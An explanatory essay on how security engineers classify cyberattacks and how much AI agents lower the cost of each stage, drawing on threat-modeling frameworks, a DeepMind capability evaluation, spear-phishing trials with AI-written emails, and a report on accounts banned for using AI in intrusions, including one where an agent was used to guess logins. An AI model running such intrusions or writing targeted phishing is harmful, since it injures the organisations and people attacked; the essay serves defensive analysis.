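# Which cyberattacks AI agents can carry out, from breaking into systems to recovering cryptographic keys

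## How security engineers divide attacks into classes

A cyberattack is an attempt to read, alter, disable or take over computer systems or data without the owner's permission. Security engineers sort cyberattacks into classes. Attacks in the same class need the same kind of access and skill, and fail for the same kinds of reason. An attacker who succeeds at one attack in a class will probably manage others in it, but that success is much weaker evidence that they can carry out attacks in another class.

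System intrusion and key recovery are two very different classes of attack. A system intrusion gives the attacker unauthorised access to a computer or network, or control of it. Key recovery gives the attacker the secret key of a cryptographic system, the string of bits that lets its holder decrypt messages or sign documents. One attack can involve both, since an intruder who searches a hacked laptop may find a key on it. But an attacker can also recover a key by cryptanalysis, which means finding a weakness in the mathematics of the algorithm and using it to work out the key, without breaking into any system.

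Human attackers have long used automated tools for both kinds of work. AI agents, which are newer, are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by running tools and reading their results. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, describes agents as systems that can take autonomous actions with real-world effects. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that they work without constant human intervention. A model that runs a network scanner, reads the output, picks a machine and writes code to try against it is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only explains how the scanner works is not.

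### Threat models

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argued that "security" means nothing until someone specifies from whom and for how long. A threat model supplies those answers by stating what the defender protects (the asset), who attacks it (the adversary), what the adversary can reach and do (the access), and what counts as success (the goal).

Suppose a criminal group wants to copy a hospital's patient records but can reach only the hospital's public website. A patched web server and decent passwords may stop it. If the group buys a nurse's login, neither defense helps much. The asset, the adversary and the goal are the same, but the change in access has made a hard attack easy. A claim that an AI agent "hacked a hospital" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what access the agent started with.

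In a threat model, an AI agent usually counts as extra skill and labour for the attacker. AI companies model misuse this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that companies state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and which attackers they have in mind, from novices to well-funded groups that run intrusion campaigns for years. It also recommends updating threat models regularly, because attackers keep finding uses for AI that the first version missed.

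*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a Microsoft memo, distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is anything that could have an undesirable effect on a system, such as a stranger reading a private file. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, such as a missing permission check. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. The code or input used to exploit it is called an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, though the word is also used for an exploit of such a flaw.

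### STRIDE, the Kill Chain, ATT&CK and attack trees

Engineers have several frameworks for describing attacks, and each classifies something different. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo introduced STRIDE, an acronym of six threats, which groups threats by the security property they violate. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) matched each of the six to its property for Microsoft's developers, who previously had to brainstorm threats without such a structure.

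| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be another person or website |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying that you sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a website |
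| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user becoming an administrator |

To apply STRIDE, a team draws a diagram of its system and checks each part for threats. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues list which threats apply to each kind of part. A data flow or data store can suffer tampering, disclosure or denial of service, and a running program can suffer all six threats. For people and outside systems that interact with the system, the concerns are spoofing and repudiation. They also warn that nobody can prove that components which are each immune to spoofing stay immune when combined, and that threats often appear only then. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that the categories overlap, since an attacker who gains extra privileges may then tamper with data.

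STRIDE is little use for telling intrusion from cryptanalysis. Stealing a decryption key from a laptop and breaking the cipher mathematically both count as information disclosure.

The Cyber Kill Chain sorts by time. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, published it in 2011 at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, borrowing the phrase from US military targeting doctrine. They divided an intrusion into seven stages:

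1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opened something.
5. Installation: a backdoor gives the attacker lasting access.
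6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker's server and waits for orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data, damages it or moves on to other machines.

The attacker must get through every stage, so one working defence breaks the chain. Patching stops the exploitation stage if a patch exists. If the flaw is a zero-day, defenders may still stop the attack at another stage. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months, in which at least one defence held each time. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unseen exploit. In March the group returned with the same exploit and a new delivery method, which got past the earlier detection. By June the defenders had detections and countermeasures from weaponization through to command and control.

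The paper concludes from this that attackers have no inherent advantage. This assumes that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep an intrusion affordable, and so leave traces that defenders recognise next time. The argument would be weaker if attackers used new tools for every attempt, and how much weaker depends on what those tools cost.

An attack chain is any such sequence of stages, from first reconnaissance to the attacker's goal. Its bottleneck is the stage whose cost or difficulty limits the whole attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks to choose what to test AI models on.

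MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers have done. The catalogue separates tactics from techniques. MITRE defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as stealing passwords (credential access) or moving between machines on the same network (lateral movement). A technique is how the attacker does it. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the current version of the part that covers company networks. Older texts list 14 tactics because they predate MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026, which split "defense evasion" into one tactic for hiding and one for disabling the defenders' tools.

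ATT&CK catalogues behaviour that has already been observed, so it lags behind what attackers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK entries. The actor with the highest risk score had used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let an AI agent chain techniques together and decide what to do next, which had no entry in the ATT&CK version of the time. MITRE's October release added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, and recorded an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as a campaign. Counting techniques is still a poor measure of an agent's capability, because the count is the same whether a person combined the techniques over a month or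 an agent did it alone.

Attack trees sort the alternative routes to one goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then breaks each way into smaller steps. In Schneier's version, a node is either an OR node, where any one child will do, or an AND node, where the attacker needs all of them. With a price on each of the lowest nodes, the rest is arithmetic:

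- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way for an attacker without special equipment to open a safe is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the employee instead. Defending one branch therefore raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest branch. Similarly, an AI agent that halves the cost of an expensive branch may leave the cost of reaching the goal unchanged.

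### Where the catalogues put keys

Several ATT&CK entries show that attackers often recover keys without any cryptanalysis. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) covers private keys that intruders find on a machine they already control. Intruders can use these keys to log in to other machines or to decrypt email they collected earlier. The examples include criminals who used stolen login keys to spread cryptocurrency-mining software, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which the group APT29 took a private key from a company's sign-on server and used it to decrypt the certificates used to confirm users' identities. The remedies include keeping keys on separate cryptographic hardware and protecting them with strong passphrases.

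MITRE covers password guessing in its entry *Brute Force* (2017). An attacker can try guesses on a live login page, where lockouts and a second login factor make this harder, or steal a file of password hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords, and test guesses against those. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1110.002 Password Cracking*, attackers usually crack the hashes on their own machines, outside the target's network. The entry on guessing also records that the intruder in the Mexican breach used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to guess logins for a remote-access service. Password guessing has little to do with breaking encryption, although both are called "brute force". It works because people choose predictable passwords, and a properly generated key isn't predictable.

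One entry, MITRE's *Weaken Encryption* (2020), involves both intrusion and codebreaking. An intruder who controls a router can change its settings so that it encrypts with far shorter keys. A two-byte key has only 65,536 possible values, and any laptop can try them all immediately. The intruder can then decrypt the traffic with little codebreaking skill, because the intrusion has already weakened the encryption.

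MITRE's other catalogue, CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), describes attack patterns in more general terms and has a separate entry for cryptanalysis. MITRE's *CAPEC-97* rates the likelihood of attack as low, the typical severity as very high and the skill required as high. The attacker needs the ciphertext (the encrypted text), knowledge of the algorithm and a weakness to exploit. The weakness may lie in the algorithm or "in how it is applied", so the entry also covers implementation flaws, which are errors in the code that runs a sound algorithm. These flaws belong in a different class from broken algorithms because a programmer can fix them.

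CAPEC's entry for trying every key is almost the opposite of its entry for cryptanalysis. MITRE rates both the skill required and the severity as low, and it lists "None" for signs that a defender might notice, because the attacker works offline. An attacker who uses cryptanalysis on recorded messages also works offline. In both cases, nothing is delivered to the victim, so most of the Kill Chain's opportunities for detection never arise.

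The AI industry's own danger thresholds fall on the intrusion side of this divide. The Frontier Model Forum has tabulated the cyber capabilities at which companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI require extra safeguards. These include zero-day exploits, complex malware and automated attacks on hardened networks, but none of the thresholds covers an attack on a cryptographic algorithm.

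### The cryptographer's threat model

Cryptographers start by assuming that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers but has not compromised either computer. Their model therefore leaves out intrusions. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes the classic version of these assumptions for the internet, from a 2003 guide for protocol designers. The guide describes protecting a conversation after one of the computers has been compromised as "extraordinarily difficult".

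The attacker also knows the algorithm. Only the key is secret. What remains to specify is the material the attacker gets to see, and cryptographers distinguish several cases of increasing strength:

- Ciphertext only. The attacker has recorded encrypted messages and nothing more.
- Known plaintext. The attacker also has the original text (the plaintext) of some of them. This is common in practice, because many files and messages begin with predictable headers.
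- Chosen plaintext. The attacker can have texts of their own choosing encrypted and study the results. With public-key encryption this comes free, since anyone may encrypt with the public key.
- Chosen ciphertext. The attacker can also submit ciphertexts and learn what they decrypt to, apart from the one under attack.

The counterpart for digital signatures is a chosen-message attack. The attacker collects valid signatures on messages they choose, then tries to produce a signature that the key's owner never made.

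Designers want a cipher to withstand the strongest of these attackers, but a cipher that fails only against a very strong attacker may still be safe in daily use. For example, an attack that needs 2^60 chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under one victim's key, shows a real weakness in the cipher, but the victim's machine would need more than 36,000 years to encrypt them at a million encryptions a second.

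"Break" also has a range of meanings. The weakest result in *CAPEC-97* is a distinguishing attack, which tells the cipher's output apart from random data but reveals no message. In increasing order of strength, other attacks yield some information about the plaintext, decrypt a particular message, or produce an equivalent of the decryption procedure without the key. Finding the key itself is a "total break". Cryptographers usually count a signature scheme as broken if an attacker can forge a valid signature on a single new message, even a meaningless one.

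The headline "AI breaks cipher" could therefore mean anything from a statistical oddity to the theft of every secret the cipher ever protected, depending on the type of break and the access the attacker is assumed to have.

### Security levels, and what 2^128 means

Cryptographers express an algorithm's strength as a security level, measured in bits. A security level of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. The security level can differ from the key length. An attacker can break RSA, a widely used public-key system, by factoring a large number, which is far faster than trying every key. A 2,048-bit RSA key therefore has a security level of only about 112 bits.

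Trying every key is the most work an attacker would need to do to break a cipher. A key of N bits has 2^N possible values, and on average the search finds the right one halfway through, after 2^(N−1) trials. (CAPEC's entry mistakenly gives the average as 2^(N/2), which for a 128-bit key would be 2^64 trials instead of 2^127.) The table below shows how long it takes to try all the keys at a trillion keys a second, which is generous for a single machine, and with a billion such machines working together.

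| Key length | All keys at 10^12 per second | All keys at 10^21 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 20 hours | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 64 bits | 7 months | a fiftieth of a second |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | 20 minutes |
| 112 bits | 160 trillion years | 160,000 years |
| 128 bits | 11 billion billion years | 11 billion years |

The bottom right entry comes from dividing 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, by 10^21 keys a second. That gives 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or 10.8 billion years, compared with about 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe.

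The 56-bit row corresponds to DES, the US encryption standard from 1977. In 1997, a network of computers found a DES key in 96 days by dividing the possible keys among themselves. In its entry, MITRE warns that computing power doubles every eighteen months, a rule of thumb known as Moore's law. Each doubling lets an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time. Even if that pace had held, it would have taken 108 years before a 128-bit key, which is 72 bits longer, could be found as quickly.

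Because the scale is logarithmic, small-sounding changes in a security level mean much larger changes in the work an attack requires. An attack that halves the level from 128 bits to 64 divides the work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, which moves the search from the bottom row of the table to the second.

A security level also depends on what people know, because it measures the best known attack. It can drop suddenly when someone publishes a better one, even if the software hasn't changed. Faster hardware reduces the protection slowly and predictably. An agent that does mathematical research could lower a security level suddenly, which is a different kind of risk from an agent that rents more computers.

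An attack's asymptotic complexity describes how its work grows as keys get longer, and its concrete complexity is the work it takes at the key sizes people actually use. Suppose, for illustration, that trying every key of a cipher takes 2^n operations, where n is the key length in bits, and somebody finds an attack that takes 2^100 × n^4. The attack's work grows polynomially rather than exponentially, so longer keys no longer help much, and theorists would rightly call the cipher broken. But at n = 128, the attack takes 2^100 × 2^28 = 2^128 operations, exactly as many as trying every key. At n = 256 it takes 2^132, far fewer than 2^256. Both 2^128 and 2^132 operations are far beyond any computer, so nobody could use the attack to read messages.

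An attack can also cut the concrete cost sharply while leaving the asymptotic cost unchanged. For example, a constant-factor improvement that reduces the work from 2^80 to 2^60 operations turns 38,000 years into 13 days on the machine that tests a trillion keys per second. Concrete cost includes time, memory and data, so if a paper reports only the number of operations, its attack may still need more storage than exists on Earth.

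### One encrypted message, six ways to read it

An attack tree can show the two classes side by side. In this example, the attacker wants to read one encrypted email and has already recorded the ciphertext. The email program uses a sound cipher with a 128-bit key, and the recipient keeps the decryption key on a laptop. The prices in the tree are invented, as Schneier's were, except for the last, which is calculated from an assumed rate of $1 an hour for the trillion-key machine.

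| Route | Steps that must all succeed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the key from the device | Get into the laptop ($15,000), then find the key and capture its passphrase ($5,000) | $20,000 |
| Exploit a code error | Find a flaw in the program's encryption code ($100,000), then use it on this message ($10,000) | $110,000 |
| Read a side channel | Get close enough to measure the laptop's timing or power use ($30,000), then work out the key from the measurements ($50,000) | $80,000 |
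| Trick a person | Pose as a colleague and have the recipient forward the text | $3,000 |
| Break the algorithm | Discover a practical weakness in the cipher | No known method |
| Try every key | Test 2^127 keys, the average for a 128-bit key | $4.7 × 10^22 |

A side channel is information that leaks from a device while it computes. Check Point Research's *Cryptographic Attacks* groups attacks that use these leaks with fault attacks, in which the attacker makes the device miscalculate, and separates both from attacks on the cipher itself.

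The attacker needs only one of the six routes, so the top node is an OR node, and reading the email costs as much as the cheapest route, which is tricking the recipient for $3,000. If the recipient's employer makes staff confirm unusual requests by telephone, the trick might cost $50,000, and the attacker would turn to the laptop at $20,000. Moving the key into a separate security chip would raise the cost of stealing it to $150,000, and the recipient would again be the cheapest target. Doubling the key length would not raise the attacker's cost in any of these cases, because trying every key already costs roughly 400 million times the yearly output of the world economy.

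Schneier came to the same conclusion in 1999 about PGP, a popular email encryption program. He wrote that people worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit RSA keys, when an attacker could get the message far more easily with a program that records keystrokes. He compared choosing the longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. His argument holds only as long as breaking the encryption mathematically is harder than the other attacks. NIST has since retired 1,024-bit RSA keys for government use because factoring kept getting easier.

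The tree only covers the cost of reading one message to one recipient, and the cheapest attack can change when the attacker wants many people's mail. Stealing a key costs about the same for each new victim, whereas the cost of breaking an algorithm is mostly the initial research, and each message after that may be cheap to read. Suppose the research costs $10 million and each decryption afterwards costs $100, while each stolen key costs $20,000. Theft is far cheaper for a single email, but breaking the algorithm costs less in total if the attacker wants one message from each of 503 or more victims.

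### Patching a system, replacing an algorithm

An intrusion depends on the flaws of a particular target, such as an unpatched server, a reused password, or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. If two hospitals run the same records system, an attack may succeed against only the one that hasn't installed last month's update. Once defenders know the flaw, they can usually fix it on their own machines without changes by anyone else. A zero-day in popular software exposes every user at once, as a broken algorithm would, but the maintainers can patch it without changing the underlying design.

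A broken algorithm can't be repaired this way. Every correct implementation has the weakness, so the only fix is to switch to a different algorithm. Both ends of a connection must support the new algorithm before either can drop the old one. Certificates need reissuing, and chips with the algorithm built into the circuit need replacing. After that network found a DES key in 1997, NIST took until 2001 to publish a successor, AES, and until 2005 to withdraw DES as a standard. DES was an easy case because people had known for two decades that its keys were short.

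Replacement also doesn't protect data that was already exposed. Patching a server keeps out later intruders, and a new cipher protects later messages, but attackers can still read messages they recorded under the old cipher for as long as they keep the recordings.

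## Where AI lowers the cost of an attack, stage by stage

Every stage of an attack chain takes time, skill or money, and some stages take far more than others. An AI agent that writes a convincing email for a few cents may be no help in laundering the money the email brings in. To judge how much AI helps attackers, we first need to know how much time, skill and money each stage takes without it.

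In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. They argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or highly skilled. An AI company could track the cost of a set of typical attacks as its models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

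### How the DeepMind framework works

To fill the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from over 20 countries. People had asked AI to look up published flaws, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive, add encryption to malware and pick out the sensitive files in a large store of documents. These were attempts, and many may have failed. With the help of databases of past incidents, the team then chose seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI:

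- phishing, which tricks people into clicking a link or giving up a password
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers

The next step was a bottleneck analysis. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen high-impact attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They had to assume that a Google expert of median skill did the work without AI. For each phase of the Kill Chain, they gave a range of working days and of direct expenses such as hardware. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck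 if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

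SolarWinds distorts the third row; without it, actions on objectives average 11% of the cost and $16,500. Under the 10% rule, an attack can have several bottlenecks, and these thirteen attacks had an average of 2.6 each. The numbers are estimates by ten people at one company, and the team picked the attacks for their exceptional impact, so an ordinary fraud gang's costs may be quite different.

Finally, the team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges involving skills that matter at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the company Pattern Labs, which had never published them, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a small system, using at most 30 commands. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard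 ones. It often got command syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations without making progress.

The model did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, followed by malware development at 30%, reconnaissance at 11% and exploiting vulnerabilities at 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues map the evasion skills mainly to the installation and command-and-control phases. Even if the model made both phases free, the attacker would save only about a tenth of the average cost. The malware score matters more because weaponization is the most expensive phase, but the score doesn't show how much the attacker would save. A model that solves 30% of malware tasks might save an expert a third of the work, or almost none if it solves only the quick ones.

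Later models have overtaken the Gemini 2.0 Flash score. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, which typically require ten or more years of experience. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can find, confirm and patch critical software flaws without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). It found a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. The bottleneck method is still useful, and the Frontier Model Forum now recommends that AI companies look for bottlenecks where AI could help attackers.

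### Free emails or half-price malware

To see why the stage matters so much, suppose a criminal group attacks companies in four stages and spends $100,000 on each attack.

| Stage | Without AI | AI writes the emails for free | AI halves the cost of the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the target | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Write the emails | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Build the malware | $80,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
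| Launder the money | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,000 | $60,000 |
| Attacks for $1 million | 10 | 10.5 | 16.7 |

The saving is the stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the fraction that AI cuts from it. Making emails free saves 5% × 100% = 5%, while halving the cost of malware saves 80% × 50% = 40%. This group would therefore gain eight times as much from an AI that speeds up malware development as from one that writes perfect phishing emails, though a demonstration of the phishing AI might well look more alarming.

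Bottlenecks also shift from one stage to another. If AI made the malware free instead of half-price, and the emails still cost $5,000, an attack would cost $20,000, half of it for researching the target. Further progress in writing malware would then save the group no money.

### Do attacks multiply only if AI helps with every limiting step?

The example assumes that the group can carry out as many attacks as it can afford. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* instead asks why criminals who carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind a week don't carry out 2,000. The institute names two kinds of limit. One is a rate-limiting step, which gets much harder the more often attackers do it. For instance, after a wave of ransomware, it may be harder to find companies that are still vulnerable. The other is a thermostatic effect, a reaction to the rising number of attacks, such as prosecution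 or retaliation.

The institute concludes that an advance in AI will greatly increase the number of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, there is no important thermostatic effect, and it doesn't help defenders just as much. By the same reasoning, the number of attacks shouldn't increase greatly if even one rate-limiting step stays as hard as before.

A step can limit the number of attacks without being expensive. Suppose the group's money launderer can handle the proceeds of only 12 attacks a year. Laundering is 5% of the cost, so it would not count as a bottleneck in the DeepMind analysis. If the price of malware halved, the group could afford 16 attacks on its $1 million but would still carry out only 12. The institute is right to criticise Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind for leaving out "softer" skills such as money laundering, and for not considering how attack and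 defence will settle into a new balance.

The claim that AI must help with every rate-limiting step holds for hard ceilings, but few real limits are that hard. It is weaker where a step gets harder gradually. Suppose the launderer can handle any number of attacks, each attack brings in $150,000, and the group attacks the easiest targets first, so each attack costs $5,000 more than the last. Without AI, the first attack costs $100,000 and the group stops at the eleventh, which only breaks even. If AI halves the price of malware, the first attack costs $60,000 and the group stops at the nineteenth. The number of attacks rises by nearly three quarters, even though AI does nothing to increase the supply of easy targets, which is the rate-limiting step.

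Attackers can also get around a limit. A group that can't launder enough money might sell its access to another group or switch to attacks that don't require laundering. And AI may loosen limits that look fixed. The institute expects little growth in network-level denial-of-service attacks, which flood the victim with traffic from hijacked machines, because attackers may run out of machines that are easy to hijack. But the supply of those machines depends on the supply of known flaws, and AI models now find new flaws themselves. The institute expects more growth in denial-of-service attacks that imitate real users of a particular website, since AI can tailor them to each target.

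### Phishing, the stage that researchers have measured

Phishing is a good test of these ideas because researchers can send the emails and count the clicks. In spear phishing, the more expensive version, the attacker researches each recipient and tailors the message.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. Nobody told them about phishing until afterwards. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

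- The first group got an adapted spam email, and 12% clicked the link.
- The second got an email by human experts, and 54% clicked.
- For the third, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed and sent the email by itself. Again 54% clicked.
- For the fourth, a person checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary, and 56% clicked.

The tie between AI and experts slightly overstates the AI's relative skill, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, about an interdisciplinary research project, while the AI tailored each message. The groups were also so small that one person's click changes their group's click rate by about four percentage points.

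The difference in cost is much clearer. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research one target and write a personalised email by hand, while the automated tool did the same job for about four cents.

They also estimated what a criminal would earn. The expected income from an email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to a payment, times the payment. That is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72 for the AI emails and $1.73 for the expert email. But they assumed that the expert spends half an hour on each email and the AI's operator one minute. Compared with earning the average US wage in an ordinary job, the expert ends up $31 an hour worse off and the operator $66 an hour better off.

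The 2.35% chance that a click earns money is the least certain of these numbers. The researchers found no credible figure for crime, so they used the median from legitimate online marketing. At the lowest rate for any industry, 0.6%, even the AI's operator would earn $11 an hour less than in an ordinary job. The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. If that took ten minutes per click, it would add $3.10 of labour at US wages to each email sent, more than the email earns. Even with those ten minutes, the scheme would still be profitable at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Once the email is nearly free, the attacker's profit depends mostly on the steps that follow it.

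### The 2026 trial

The 54% click rate now appears in risk forecasts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) contrasts it with a 2022 projection in which AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions. A much larger trial has since found a far lower rate.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. They could personalise emails only for the 4,010 employees about whom they found public information. Given only an email address, their system read the top five search results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender and composed the message. It used only open models on the researchers' own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid being monitored by an AI company. For comparison, a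 senior phishing researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two minutes for writing per email.

| | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Czybik and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 employees |
| Clicks on generic emails | 12% | 4.1% if human-written, 3.7% if AI-written |
| Clicks on experts' targeted emails | 54% (one text for the group) | 24.2% (one text per person) |
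| Clicks on AI-personalised emails | 54% | 10.4% |
| Human time per personalised email | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |
| AI cost per email | $0.04 | $0.03 |

(The study gives the AI-personalised rate as 10.0%, but that divides the clicks by emails sent. The other three rates divide by emails delivered, which here gives 330 out of 3,177, or 10.4%.)

The human expert's emails clearly drew more clicks per email than the AI's, though the expert's 24.2% click rate is imprecise because only 99 emails were delivered. The AI cost far less per click. At three cents an email, it cost 29 cents a click, while the expert spent about 29 minutes per click, which costs $2.64 even at the Russian wage from the earlier trial.

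Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That seems too high, because most of the generic emails went to employees without a public profile, who were less likely to click. The researchers also sent generic emails to control groups of people with public profiles, about 300 for each version. On average, about 7% of them clicked on the AI-written generic email and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with these groups, personalisation multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2.1.

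BIFOLD, the researchers' own institute, argues in *AI Goes Phishing* that the real effect is probably larger, because the models were simple and the staff had been trained and knew a test was coming. The spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it, so having to bypass it for the trial is unlikely to have inflated the result much.

More information about a person didn't make the emails more effective. The click rate was 6.3% among employees with the longest profiles and 12.7% among those with the shortest. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile and lose the concrete details, but when they had only two or three facts, they used them directly. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails with increasing amounts of workplace detail on 180 US workers. Each extra level of detail raised by 28% the odds that workers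 said they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers knew the emails were simulated, so their stated intentions can't stand in for click rates.

It is unclear whether people still write better phishing emails than AI. In another study from the same university, AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*.

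### What happens after the click

A click on its own seldom gives the attacker anything. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) describes data from the training company Pistachio, which ran simulated phishing on 123,692 users over a year. Construction departments did worst, with a cumulative click rate of 41%, but only 16% gave away login details. In organisations that had trained for twelve months, employees reported suspicious emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked. A single report can lead the security team to delete similar messages from everyone else's inbox, so sending thousands of emails also makes an attacker more likely to be discovered. This is a company-scale example of the thermostatic effect that the Golden Gate Institute describes.

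AI can also help filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify 381 emails, and it caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 15%, which no company could tolerate in its staff's mail. The university's filter caught almost nothing. On this evidence, AI has so far cut the cost of writing targeted emails more than it has improved the defences in use, so the institute's third condition seems to hold for phishing.

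The first condition is more doubtful. The institute lists moving through the network, gaining extra privileges and finding valuable data as bottlenecks in phishing attacks on organisations. Cheap emails don't help with those steps, although agents might. Scams on individuals often don't require these steps, and the institute expects AI agents to increase the number of such scams, particularly those in which the scammer has to keep up a conversation with the victim.

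### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and gives some idea of which stages of an attack attackers use AI for. Preparation was the most common use, with 560 of the accounts (67.3%) using AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement from one machine to another.

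This fits the DeepMind cost estimates fairly well, since weaponization was the most expensive phase there. But preparing an attack is hard to separate from carrying it out. Guru and colleagues also found that 56% of the accounts used AI to collect data from a victim's machine, and that count may include people who asked for a data-stealing program but hadn't yet broken into anything.

Over the year, the use of AI shifted towards the stages after entry. From the first six months to the second, its use to list the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that gap may come from the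 scoring method, which gives such techniques a high weight.

The study found little connection between an attacker's skill and the number of techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 ATT&CK techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a defender who counts techniques to tell amateurs from professionals would often be wrong. Anthropic thinks AI weakened this connection, because a model can supply the techniques an attacker lacks. That is plausible, but the study has no comparable group of attackers from before AI, so it can't show that the connection used to be stronger.

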